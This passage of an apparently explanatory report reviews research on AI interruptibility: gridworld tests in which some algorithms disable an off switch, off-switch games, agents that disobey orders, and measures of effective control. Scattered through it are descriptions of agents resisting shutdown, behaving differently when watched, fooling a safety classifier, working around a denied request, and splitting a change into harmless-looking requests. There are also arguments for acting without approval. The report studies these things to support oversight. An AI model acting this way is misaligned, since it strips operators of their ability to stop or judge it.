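Langlois and Everitt demonstrated the difference with a choice among three options worth 1, 0 and −1. A mechanism between the agent and the options tended to select those the agent was least likely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and earned −0.46 on average. *Evolution strategies*, a method that tries variations of a policy and keeps those that earn more, learned to choose the worst option 65 percent of the time, so the mechanism usually selected the best one and the average reward was 0.55. In a separate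 experiment, one of the methods learned to behave differently when a supervisor was checking it.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two small tests that show why ignoring overrides is sometimes good and sometimes bad. In both, the agent moves around a grid one square at a time.

In the first, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. Its route passes through a square where it has a 50 percent chance of being held until the attempt ends. The agent can prevent this by detouring to press a button that disables the off switch. Pressing the button earns more points on average, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

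In the other, the agent is on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points and can drink some whisky worth 5. If it does, it moves at random 90 percent of the time from then on and takes much longer to reach the coin. The whisky represents any kind of self-damage that makes the agent's later actions unreliable.

Langlois and Everitt ran four learning algorithms on both tests, using a smaller grid for the whisky to make training easier.

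| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms did what the designers wanted in both tests. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone because they ignored interruptions. For the same reason, they ignored the effect of the whisky and valued the route to the coin as if they could still walk straight to it. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned that the whisky would disrupt their later actions, but they learned the same about the off switch. In the off-switch test, individual runs of virtual Sarsa sometimes changed strategy during training, so its results were less stable than the table suggests.

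An agent can pass both tests if the designer decides which changes count as overrides. The software should record the action the agent carried out when the operator interrupts, but the action its policy chose when the whisky makes it stumble, treating the stumble as part of the environment. A Q-learning agent would then leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky. This solution does not work if the override depends on more than the agent's choice in its current state, as when a supervisor examines its whole policy.

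Such record-keeping details also had a large effect in the earlier experiments. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, did not learn to disable the off switch. This result depended on recording the action that the agent carried out when interrupted, and they had to change their software to do so. An engineer who recorded the agent's intended action instead could lose the protection without noticing.

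### Ignoring an override or learning from it?

A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn from interruptions, so the warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain and the operator will have to fetch it every time. Orseau and Armstrong accept this drawback because they assume the reward already describes the task correctly. But operators of real robots often step in because the reward is wrong or because the robot hasn't yet learned the task.

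A robot can learn from the operator's judgement without treating the interruption as a loss. It can copy the operator's action or learn that the operator preferred that action to its own, as it does with PACT. It then has a reason to act differently in that situation, but the missed reward gives it no reason to prevent the operator from stepping in. An agent that is unsure of its goal could also treat the override as evidence about what the operator wants.

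Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted attempt from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For instance, if the operator takes over whenever an arm is about to hit a glass, the remaining data contain only attempts in which the arm got past the glass safely, so the route would look safer than it is.

### Do these results apply to large models?

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that store a separate value for every combination of state and action and try each combination an unlimited number of times. A large neural network meets neither condition, and it estimates values for new situations from those it has encountered. An override in one situation can therefore affect its behaviour in others.

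The evidence from small neural networks is mixed. Rainbow left the off switch alone, as the theory predicts, but a second algorithm, A2C, learned to disable it. Leike and colleagues had turned off the part of standard Rainbow that learns from several steps at a time. When they used three steps in the whisky test, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. This suggests that interruptions would also have some effect on what the standard version learns, since the actions in those three steps can include the operator's.

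HIL-SERL is closer to a practical system. To estimate the value of the next state, it uses the action its own policy would choose, even if the operator was in control. Virtual Sarsa does the same, so in theory the robot should ignore takeovers. But Liu and colleagues found that similar training overvalued the mistakes that came before a rescue. A robot with that bias might learn to rely on its operator, which safe interruptibility is also supposed to prevent.

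The most relevant algorithms for large language models are probably *policy-gradient* methods, which developers often use to train them. These methods, which include A2C, adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried a simple one, REINFORCE, on their three-option test, where it earned −0.54 and behaved differently from all the other algorithms. They left the explanation to future work.

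There is also some evidence that a learning agent can defeat an automatic override. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a program learned to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent, without being told to, learned to produce inputs that fooled the program.

All these effects arise during training. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that most policies stop adapting once training ends. If an operator overrides a robot with a fixed policy, the robot will do the same thing next time unless someone retrains it on the record of the override. A software agent based on a language model, however, can take earlier messages into account without further training. If the operator denies a request, the agent may look for another way to do the task within the same session. The equations above don't describe that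 behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues also question the diagrams that Langlois and Everitt used to work out which algorithms have an incentive to avoid overrides, because the same diagram can be interpreted in more than one way. The equations and gridworld results do not depend on the diagrams, so this criticism does not affect them.

The small experiments show that reinforcement learning does not always produce an agent that resists being overridden, and that the choice of algorithm can make the difference. They are of little help in predicting what a particular large model will do. Its developers would have to override it repeatedly during training and check whether it starts to avoid the operator, work around the controls or depend on being rescued.

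## When should the agent follow the operator's input?

Some of the learning algorithms in the last section left the off switch alone only because they ignored interruptions. An agent that takes interruptions into account can have a better reason to leave it alone, because the operator may know something the agent does not. The strength of that reason depends on how sure the agent is of its plan and how reliable it thinks the operator is. It also matters whether the input is "stop" or "do this", because an order can require the agent to do something harmful, while a stop usually ends what it is doing.

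### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice as a game between an agent and an operator. The agent has an action in mind, and U is the value of that action to the operator. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the operator, but only the operator knows U. The agent has to rely on a probability distribution over the values U might take. It moves first and has three options:

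- *Act* at once without giving the operator a say, which yields U.
- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Wait*, which means showing the operator the planned action and letting them either permit it or press the off switch.

An operator who always judges correctly permits the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, or max(U, 0) for short. The expected values are:

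acting = E[U]
switching off = 0
waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average cannot be lower than the value of either alternative. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose a software agent plans to tidy a shared folder. It estimates a 90 percent chance that this would be worth +10 to the operator, and a 10 percent chance that it would be worth −20 because someone still needs the old files.

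| Agent's choice | If the action is good (90%) | If the action is bad (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Waiting is worth 2 more than acting because the operator prevents an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2. For the same reason, free information never hurts someone who uses it well. Here the information is the operator's answer, from which the agent learns whether U is positive.

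This works only if the agent expects the operator's answer to depend on U. If it treats the off switch as a random event, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. If the operator decided by tossing a coin, for example, waiting would be worth only 3.5.

The incentive to wait also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent put the chance of harm at 1 percent instead of 10, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so the operator's judgement would add only 0.2.

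### Operators who make mistakes

Now suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

Waiting is worth more than 7, the value of acting, only if the operator's error rate, e, is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the operator is wrong 30 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5.7, and an agent that cares only about the operator's interests will act without asking. The more confident agent, which puts the chance of harm at 1 percent, stops asking once the operator's error rate passes about 2 percent.

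Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any set of beliefs and allowed the two kinds of mistake to have different probabilities. If the operator blocks a bad action with probability q and a good one with probability f, waiting in the folder example is worth

7 + 2q − 9f.

An operator who often blocks good actions does more harm here than one who often allows bad ones, because good actions are nine times as common. Anthropic's testers, described earlier, rejected 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If an operator catches that share of bad actions, waiting for approval is better than acting without it only if the operator blocks fewer than about 3 percent of good actions. So if people barely read approval prompts, even a well-meaning agent may have no reason to wait for their answer.

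People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the formula

probability of permitting the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/n)),

where n measures how erratic the operator is. If n is 5, the operator permits the good action 88 percent of the time and the bad one only 2 percent of the time, and waiting is worth 7.9. If n is 10, the figures are 73 and 12 percent, and waiting is worth 6.3. Nearly all of the loss comes from stopping good actions, since the bad action is so harmful that even an erratic operator usually notices.

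Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not recognise a driving fault or respond sensibly to one. They conclude that giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

A designer could try to preserve the incentive to wait by making the agent less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which the agent received a rough estimate of what a customer wanted. When the agent treated the estimate as less reliable than it was, it was more willing to wait but worse at choosing which action to propose, so the customer got less value. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true reliability of the estimate.

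### When the stop comes too late

In the published game, the operator answers before the agent acts. Many agents instead start work while the operator watches, ready to stop them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not model this case, so the extension below is original to this report.

Suppose the agent acts at once, and an operator who never makes mistakes stops a bad action after a share d of the harm is done. The expected value is

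0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 × d = 9 − 2d.

If d is 0, supervision is as good as waiting for approval. If d is 1, the value is 7, the same as if there were no switch. In the Tempe crash, d was close to 1, because the operator began to steer only just before the impact. For the agent that deleted part of Summer Yue's inbox, it was between 0 and 1.

Mistakes and delay can be combined in one formula. If the benefit of a good action builds up at the same rate as the harm of a bad one, the expected value is

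7 + (1 − d)(2q − 9f).

If a late mistaken stop loses only the benefit still to come, delay brings the value of the switch closer to zero but cannot make a useful switch harmful. However, half-finished work is often worth nothing, so a mistaken stop then wastes the whole benefit, however late it comes. The total value becomes 7 + 2q(1 − d) − 9f, where q is the share of bad actions stopped, d is the share of the harm done before the stop, and f is the share of good actions stopped. If an operator catches every bad action but also stops 10 percent of the good ones, the total is 8.1 when they stop actions immediately. It falls to 6.5 when they stop them after 80 percent of the harm is done, which is less than the 7 they would get with no switch.

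Waiting for approval has a downside too, since the agent sits idle and the operator has to read the request. With an accurate operator, waiting is better than acting under supervision only if the loss from waiting is less than 2d. For a robot arm moving slowly above a table, d is close to 0, so the operator might as well let it start. An email that nobody can recall does all its harm as soon as the agent sends it, so the agent should ask first.

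### When each side knows something the other does not

The operator in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, the *File Deletion Game*, an operator wants to delete some files, and the agent has obtained code to do it. The operator's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is either legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. Only the operator knows the version, and only the agent knows the type of code.

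| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Modern code crashes the older system, but legacy code on the newer system just fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always asks. An operator with version 1.0 does not know which code they would be running and expects an average value of −1, so they refuse. An operator with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. Across all four combinations, the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

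The best policy is for the agent to run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code. The operator answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. The operator previously refused it there in case it was modern. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An agent that shares the operator's goals can therefore do better by sometimes acting without asking, even though the operator is perfectly rational.

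The agent would do better still if it could tell the operator which type of code it had. It could then ask every time, and the operator could approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this result: an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the operator without any loss. In this example, the prompt needs to convey only one bit, the type of code. "This code works only on version 2.0" would help the operator far more than the code would.

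Giving the operator more information can make the agent ask less often. Another version of the game has three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the operator can see only the first digit, the best policy is for the agent always to ask, and the average result is 1. If the operator can see the full number, the average rises to 4/3, but the agent asks about only one of the two types of code. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the agent goes from always asking to almost never asking when it is allowed to send one more kind of message.

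These changes help the operator on average if both the operator and the agent act optimally. If the operator ignores what the agent's decision to ask reveals, extra information can make the outcome worse. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves its operator.

The File Deletion Game gives the agent only one decision, so acting without asking and disabling the off switch are the same move. A real agent could run the legacy code without asking and still stop if the operator told it to. The game is therefore a good argument against asking about everything, but a much weaker one for ignoring an operator who has already pressed "stop".

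### When the operator gives an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an operator who orders one of several actions in each round. The agent either follows the order or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, which for a feeding robot might include the type of food and the size of the bite. The operator knows the weights, which represent their preferences, and the agent has to estimate them from the orders.

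Milli and colleagues prove that if the operator sometimes gives a poor order and the agent's model is correct, the best possible agent disobeys some orders and does better than one that always obeys. If the operator never makes mistakes, the best agent always obeys.

An agent can do better than following every order because it can learn from all of the operator's orders together. Suppose someone has ordered tofu 19 times when rice was next to it, and the twentieth order is for rice. If their joystick often slips, the order for rice may be a mistake. An operator who makes more errors has more to gain from an agent that can overrule mistaken orders, but the agent takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less reliable evidence.

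The proof assumes that the operator's preferences stay the same. Someone who has eaten tofu 19 times may be tired of it, and an agent with a fixed model of their tastes would have trouble telling boredom from a mistake.

A more serious problem arises when the agent's model leaves out something the operator cares about. Suppose a feeding robot can offer a small, medium or large bite, and size is the only feature in its model. The large bite is best if the operator likes large bites, and the small one is best if they like small bites. The medium bite is never the single best choice, whatever weight the model gives to size, so the agent will treat every order for a medium bite as a mistake. The operator may want more food but find the large bite hard to chew, and the model cannot represent how hard a bite is to chew.

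In simulations with ten possible actions, agents whose models were missing features disobeyed more often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than an agent that always obeyed. Agents whose models had extra features were more obedient than those with the correct model, and still did better than the agent that always obeyed. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

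An agent can also check its own model for missing features. Milli and colleagues had an agent obey its first ten orders unconditionally and work out, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had no others to learn from. An agent with a good model should almost always find that it would have, because a single order is usually consistent with some set of preferences. If the agent would have disobeyed too many of the orders, it concluded that its model was incomplete and kept obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not.

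The check works for an agent that uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the set of preferences that makes the observed orders most probable. Such an agent follows the first order if any preferences in its model could justify it. Misjudging how reliable the operator is doesn't change the agent's actions. The theoretically best agent has neither property, because it also considers its prior beliefs about what people want. If those beliefs are wrong, it can reject a reasonable first order.

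Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. They simulated operators who had fixed preferences and made random mistakes. Real people also misunderstand situations and make the same mistake repeatedly, and an agent could easily take a repeated mistake for a preference.

### The case for always accepting a stop

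An agent's uncertainty about the operator's payoff gives it a reason to accept a stop only while that uncertainty is realistic. Ryan Carey criticised this reliance on uncertainty in 2018. Garber and colleagues note that his work drops the assumption that the agent and operator have exactly the same payoffs. The agent maximises its own model of the operator's payoff, and that model may be wrong.

In the folder example, suppose the true chance of harm is 10 percent, but the agent estimates it at 1 percent, and the operator gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. At the true chance of harm, acting is worth 7 and waiting 8.45. The error in the agent's model makes the operator's judgement more valuable, but also leads the agent to bypass it.

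Better information would not necessarily solve this. In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about U only from the operator's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that observes everything the operator observes gains nothing by asking. An operator might still want to be able to stop a very well-informed agent, but uncertainty would no longer give that agent a reason to let itself be stopped.

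A mistaken stop is also often cheaper than the game assumes, because the operator can restart the agent. Suppose someone reviews every stop in the folder example and restarts the good actions, at a cost of 1 each. With an error rate of e, waiting is then worth

9 − 0.9e − 2e = 9 − 2.9e.

This is better than acting as long as e is below about 0.69, compared with a threshold of 0.18 when a mistaken stop was permanent. If stopped work is easy to resume, the agent should accept stops even from a very unreliable operator.

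A stop rule without exceptions is also easier to test. An engineer can press the button a thousand times, and any failure to stop is a fault. If the agent may ignore a stop for a good enough reason, the engineer has to judge its reason every time it keeps going.

Refusal can be the cautious choice when the operator's input is an order to act, but it rarely is when the input is a stop. If an agent refuses to delete a folder, the files remain, and the operator can explain the request or delete them by hand. If it refuses to stop deleting files, the damage continues, and the operator may have no other way to prevent it.

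Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* bars the models the company develops itself from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The second rule supports the first, because an operator who cannot see what a model is planning may not realise that they should stop it. The draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Microsoft released the draft for public consultation that month, and it is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

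### Objections to unconditional stopping

Stopping can be dangerous, as it is for a car in a motorway lane, so the designer can decide in advance that "stop" means leaving the road and parking. The agent would still have to pull over when told to stop, but it could choose where.

The wrong person might also press the button, like the toddler in the self-driving car. If "stop" means parking safely and calling an adult, the toddler's mistake only causes a delay, and the car need not be allowed to overrule the toddler. Milli and colleagues use a similar example in which a child accidentally switches a car to manual driving. That input is much more dangerous because it makes the child the driver, so a car should refuse it even if the car accepts every stop. A software agent can check that a stop comes from someone with the authority to give it, which is the equivalent of keeping the button away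 from a toddler.

The objection is strongest for agents whose job is to prevent accidents. When an aircraft is seconds from the ground, its collision-avoidance system has no safe state to stop in, and a disoriented pilot who switches it off may die. A backup system or a second person's confirmation could help, but either would make the stop conditional. Unconditional stopping lets the pilot overrule the system when it is wrong, but people will sometimes die because a pilot stopped it when it was right. For a system with a long record of doing one narrow job well, those deaths may outweigh that benefit. A general-purpose software agent has no such record across all the tasks people give it, and pausing it seldom endangers anyone.

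Designers also have to build an agent that follows the rule they write. Wängberg and colleagues list several approaches besides uncertainty. Designers can try to make an agent *indifferent*, so that it values being stopped as much as continuing. They can keep it from learning that anyone could shut it down. Or they can make it prefer being shut down, which limits the harm it can do, but it will then switch itself off as soon as it has the power to cause any.

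According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work by Soares and colleagues achieved at best an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist a stop, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to warn the operator about a problem. An uncertain agent has reason to do both, as long as it thinks the operator's judgement is useful.

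Designers can combine the two ideas. An agent can use its uncertainty to decide when to ask and whether an order makes sense, while a separate mechanism carries out every authorised stop regardless of the agent's calculations. With such a stop button, Yue could have used her phone to end the deletions.

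## Can an operator keep the controls and still lose control?

Even with a dependable stop button, an operator may lose control. An agent can carry out every input it receives and still arrange things so that few of them, apart from the stop command, affect the outcome.

The Queen's Dilemma, a thought experiment from 2024, uses chess to show how an operator can keep the controls and still lose control. One AI plays White, while a person and another AI play Black together. On each of Black's turns, the person rolls a die. If it lands on six, they may move only the queen, or pass. Otherwise, their AI partner moves, and it can move any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed between a person and an agent that acts many times while the person is thinking. In a game of forty moves, the person can expect fewer than seven turns.

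Suppose the person tells the partner to put winning above all else. If the partner is a much better player, it has a reason to limit the damage the person could do, for example by surrounding the queen with Black's own pieces. The person keeps formal control, since they can still make any legal queen move after rolling a six, but they have little effective control if the queen has almost nowhere to go. A queen sometimes gets hemmed in during ordinary play, which few people would mind, but people would probably mind if their partner did it deliberately because it expected them to blunder.

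### What if the agent shares the person's goals?

The person presumably wants both to play and to win, and the dilemma arises because the instruction mentions only winning. An agent that fully shared the person's goals would give weight to their wish to take part, and would accept a lower chance of winning to leave the queen some freedom. If "winning" already included that wish, at the right weight, the agent could pursue winning without restraint and the person would have no complaint.

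This reply works for an agent that has the person's goals exactly right. A program can check whether Black has won, but it is hard to say how many lost games a free queen is worth. The answer may also change during a game, since someone might enjoy choosing moves in a comfortable position but want the partner to take over in a dangerous one. A designer could easily leave this wish out of the agent's model, and the agents that Milli and colleagues simulated disobeyed too often when their models left out something the operator cared about.

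Hemming in the queen also hurts the partner, which then has to play without its strongest piece against an opponent with no such handicap. It may do better to leave the queen free and accept an occasional bad move. The person has some bargaining power too, because they can threaten to play badly on purpose unless the partner leaves them a real choice.

That protection exists only because the partner needs the piece the person controls. A software agent seldom needs its operator's approval prompt in the same way. It could split one large, questionable change into twenty small requests that each look harmless, without hurting its work. The operator could still refuse each request, but would never get to judge the change as a whole.

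### Two chess programs on one side

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar arrangement without human players. Each side had a strong chess program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which one played. The weak program imitated online players at about the 20th percentile. One side's strong program was Leela, which plays at a superhuman level, and the other side's was designed to work with a weak partner.

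The most successful design accounted for who might make the next two moves and used a model of the weak players to predict their moves. It scored 66.5 percent against Leela's team, counting a draw as half a win, but only 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its team's winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. However, its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. Some of that difference came from helping its own partner and some from setting traps for the other side's weak player.

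A strong agent that aims only to win can therefore gain by adapting to a weak partner. However, these figures do not measure how much influence the partner had. A weak player loses little per move if the good moves are easy to find, but also if all the available moves are about equally good and the player's choice hardly matters.

In another version, the strong program named a type of piece and the weak one chose a move with it. The best design scored about 60 percent against Leela's team, even though its instructions led its partner to slightly worse moves than the partner would have chosen alone. It gained mainly by causing the other team to make mistakes. A team's results can therefore improve while its weaker member contributes less, so good results are not evidence that an operator has effective control.

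### Measuring effective control in bits

One way to measure effective control is to treat the operator's inputs as messages and the later state of the world as what arrives. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment in state s = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the input, S′ is the later state, and I is the number of bits of information about A in S′. The maximum is over all ways of choosing inputs, so empowerment describes what the operator could do from the current state, regardless of what they actually do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. In their version, and in the review *Empowerment* (2013), the same person or machine both acts and perceives the result.

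Suppose a switch has two positions, "carry on" and "stop". The first always works, but the second takes effect only with probability r. The empowerment it gives is

log₂[1 + r(1 − r)^((1 − r)/r)] bits.

| How often "stop" takes effect | Bits per use |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| Never | 0 |

All five switches look the same and give the operator the same formal control. With the 10 percent switch, the operator would have to try 22 times for a 90 percent chance of stopping the agent.

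In the chess game, a queen with 16 legal moves gives the person 4 bits on their turn, if we ignore passing and look at the board immediately afterwards. A queen with only two legal moves gives 1 bit. The person makes only one in six of Black's moves, so the averages are 0.67 and 0.17 bits per Black move. But if we look only at who wins, and the partner can win from all 16 resulting positions, the person's choice gives 0 bits. The measure therefore depends on which outcomes we count.

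### Training agents to increase empowerment

Some researchers have used empowerment as a goal for assistive agents, because the agent then does not have to guess what the person wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) first tried this with a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks that only the agent could move. An agent that inferred the person's goal from two candidates always succeeded if the right goal was one of them. If it was not, the person reached the goal in only 55 percent of trials, because the agent sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave the agent no further clues. An agent that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, although the person needed 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6.

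Du and colleagues then added an empowerment bonus to Reddy and colleagues' *Lunar Lander* copilot. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the software instead simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied. Twenty people landed successfully in 33 percent of attempts with the bonus and 17 percent without it. They also agreed more strongly, on average, that they had enough control (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

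An agent that maximises a person's options can prevent them from using those options. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Hovering scores highly because the spacecraft can still reach many positions, but the pilot cannot land it.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a related measure, how much information a person's actions carry about future states, which may be many steps away. The agent learns to help the person reach situations where they will have more influence later. That influence may not be over anything the person cares about.

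*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant that maximised empowerment would leave a person unable to reach their goal. The person has one of four goals and three turns to reach it. One version of the assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches. Each turn offers eight choices, including doing nothing, so the person has 3 bits of empowerment per turn and 9 in total. The other version freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. It gives the person only 3.7 bits, because there are 13 possible outcomes, one for each goal on each turn and one for reaching none.

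Information can also get through without helping the person. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and a device delivers the chosen one in 90 percent of attempts. If someone crosses the wires, it delivers the other one just as often. Both devices convey about 0.53 bits per attempt about which goal the person chose, but the second delivers that goal only 10 percent of the time. This assumes the person keeps using the device as before, since someone who noticed the fault could choose the opposite input.

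Ruiz-Serra and colleagues get better guarantees from a measure that Heitzig and Potham proposed. It combines the person's chances of reaching each goal they might have, if they tried. In 1,000 simulated environments, this measure and empowerment often ranked situations differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, even though every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were crossed. But Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a list of goals, so it can miss the same things that goal inference misses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not recommend any of these measures as a safe objective by itself.

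Giving the operator more control can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated assistants that helped one person in a space shared with a bystander. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the environments.

### Does more help make people feel less in control?

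Designers often ask operators how much control they felt they had, a feeling psychologists call the *sense of agency*. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested how it changes with how much the software helps. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a seven-jointed robot arm towards a can. The software blended the direction of their command with the direction of the can, giving the agent a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, which always determined the arm's speed.

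Each participant made five pairs of attempts without knowing the agent's share. After each pair, they rated the second attempt on four statements, such as whether the arm had moved as if it was "obeying my will". Ratings on all four fell as the agent's share increased. Most of the drop was between 25 and 75 percent, with no significant difference between 0 and 25 percent or between 75 and 100 percent.

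The arm also took a shorter path when it had more help, so people tended to feel more in control on longer, less efficient paths (correlation 0.52). The agent's share affected both the path and the feeling of control, so the correlation does not mean that feeling in control makes people steer badly. Some attempts with a lot of help had both an efficient path and a rating above neutral.

In a second part of the study, participants set the agent's share themselves with a dial. The average share was near 100 percent in 20.3 percent of trials and zero in only 4.7 percent, so many people accepted help that made them feel less in control. The average was close to 50 percent in just over half of the trials, but the dial started there and people usually left it alone.

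Other experiments have found the opposite. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The software secretly reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. Participants felt more in control when it removed a third of the error than when it did nothing, and the feeling began to decline only when it removed more than 90 percent. At 90 percent, an error that would have put the cursor 10 centimetres off target put it only 1 centimetre off. With full automation, the joystick had no effect on the cursor, and participants felt less in control than they did with no help.

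The difference is probably due to how obvious the help was. Ueda and colleagues' software made people look better at what they were already trying to do, while the robot arm could visibly move in a different direction from the joystick. Collier and colleagues found that people tended to feel less in control when the angle between their command and the arm's movement was larger, and suggested that software could monitor this angle.

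Automated assistance can also take over a whole decision. Ueda and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which people had to avoid another aircraft by choosing a new heading, setting it and confirming it. As the software took over more of these steps, people felt less in control.

Some researchers measure people's sense of control indirectly, by asking them to judge the time between an action and its effect. People usually judge this time to be shorter when they feel they caused the effect. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes a study by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. The shortening persisted with mild help but was significantly weaker with medium or high help.

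Help can sometimes increase a robot operator's feeling of control too. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), thirty people used two robot arms to handle blocks and test tubes. Those without help rated their overall control at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.5 for those whose help followed fixed rules and 7.4 for those whose help began when software classified them as frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. Each group had only ten people, and the software's classifications matched people's own descriptions of their emotional state only 26 percent of the time, so the study is weak evidence that detecting emotions caused the improvement.

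A designer can also restrict help to part of the movement. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) reports a seven-day test in the home of Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and controlled a mobile robot by moving his head. When he turned on the help, the software used certain joints to line up the gripper with an object and left the others to him. This division makes it clear which movements are his. Fetching a drink took 70 percent less time with the help on, and the paper reports that he kept control of the robot, though the test involved only one experienced user.

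### When felt and effective control come apart

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored any command that would turn it away. The dot also responded 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 seconds late.

| Delay | Commands ignored with help | Felt control compared with no help |
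|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 31.5% | About the same |
| 0.4 s | 43.5% | Higher |
| 0.7 s | 50.4% | Higher |

With the longer delays, the students felt more in control when the computer ignored almost half of their commands. The researchers had warned them that the dot might sometimes not respond, but only one student noticed that many commands had no effect as the dot headed for the square. Wen and colleagues suggest that people infer control from success. According to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people's ratings of control follow their performance even when they know that something else was largely responsible for it.

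The help gave the students more control over one outcome, since they reached the square faster. But they lost the ability to go anywhere else, and they had no reason to notice because they were all trying to reach the square.

People can also feel less in control even when their inputs still work. In the trials without help, the computer carried out every command, but students felt less in control as the delay increased. This was partly because delay made steering harder, but in the researchers' statistical model, the direct effect of delay accounted for more of the drop than worse performance did. In Javdani and colleagues' study, participants reached the objects they wanted sooner with hindsight optimisation than with blending, yet felt less in control.

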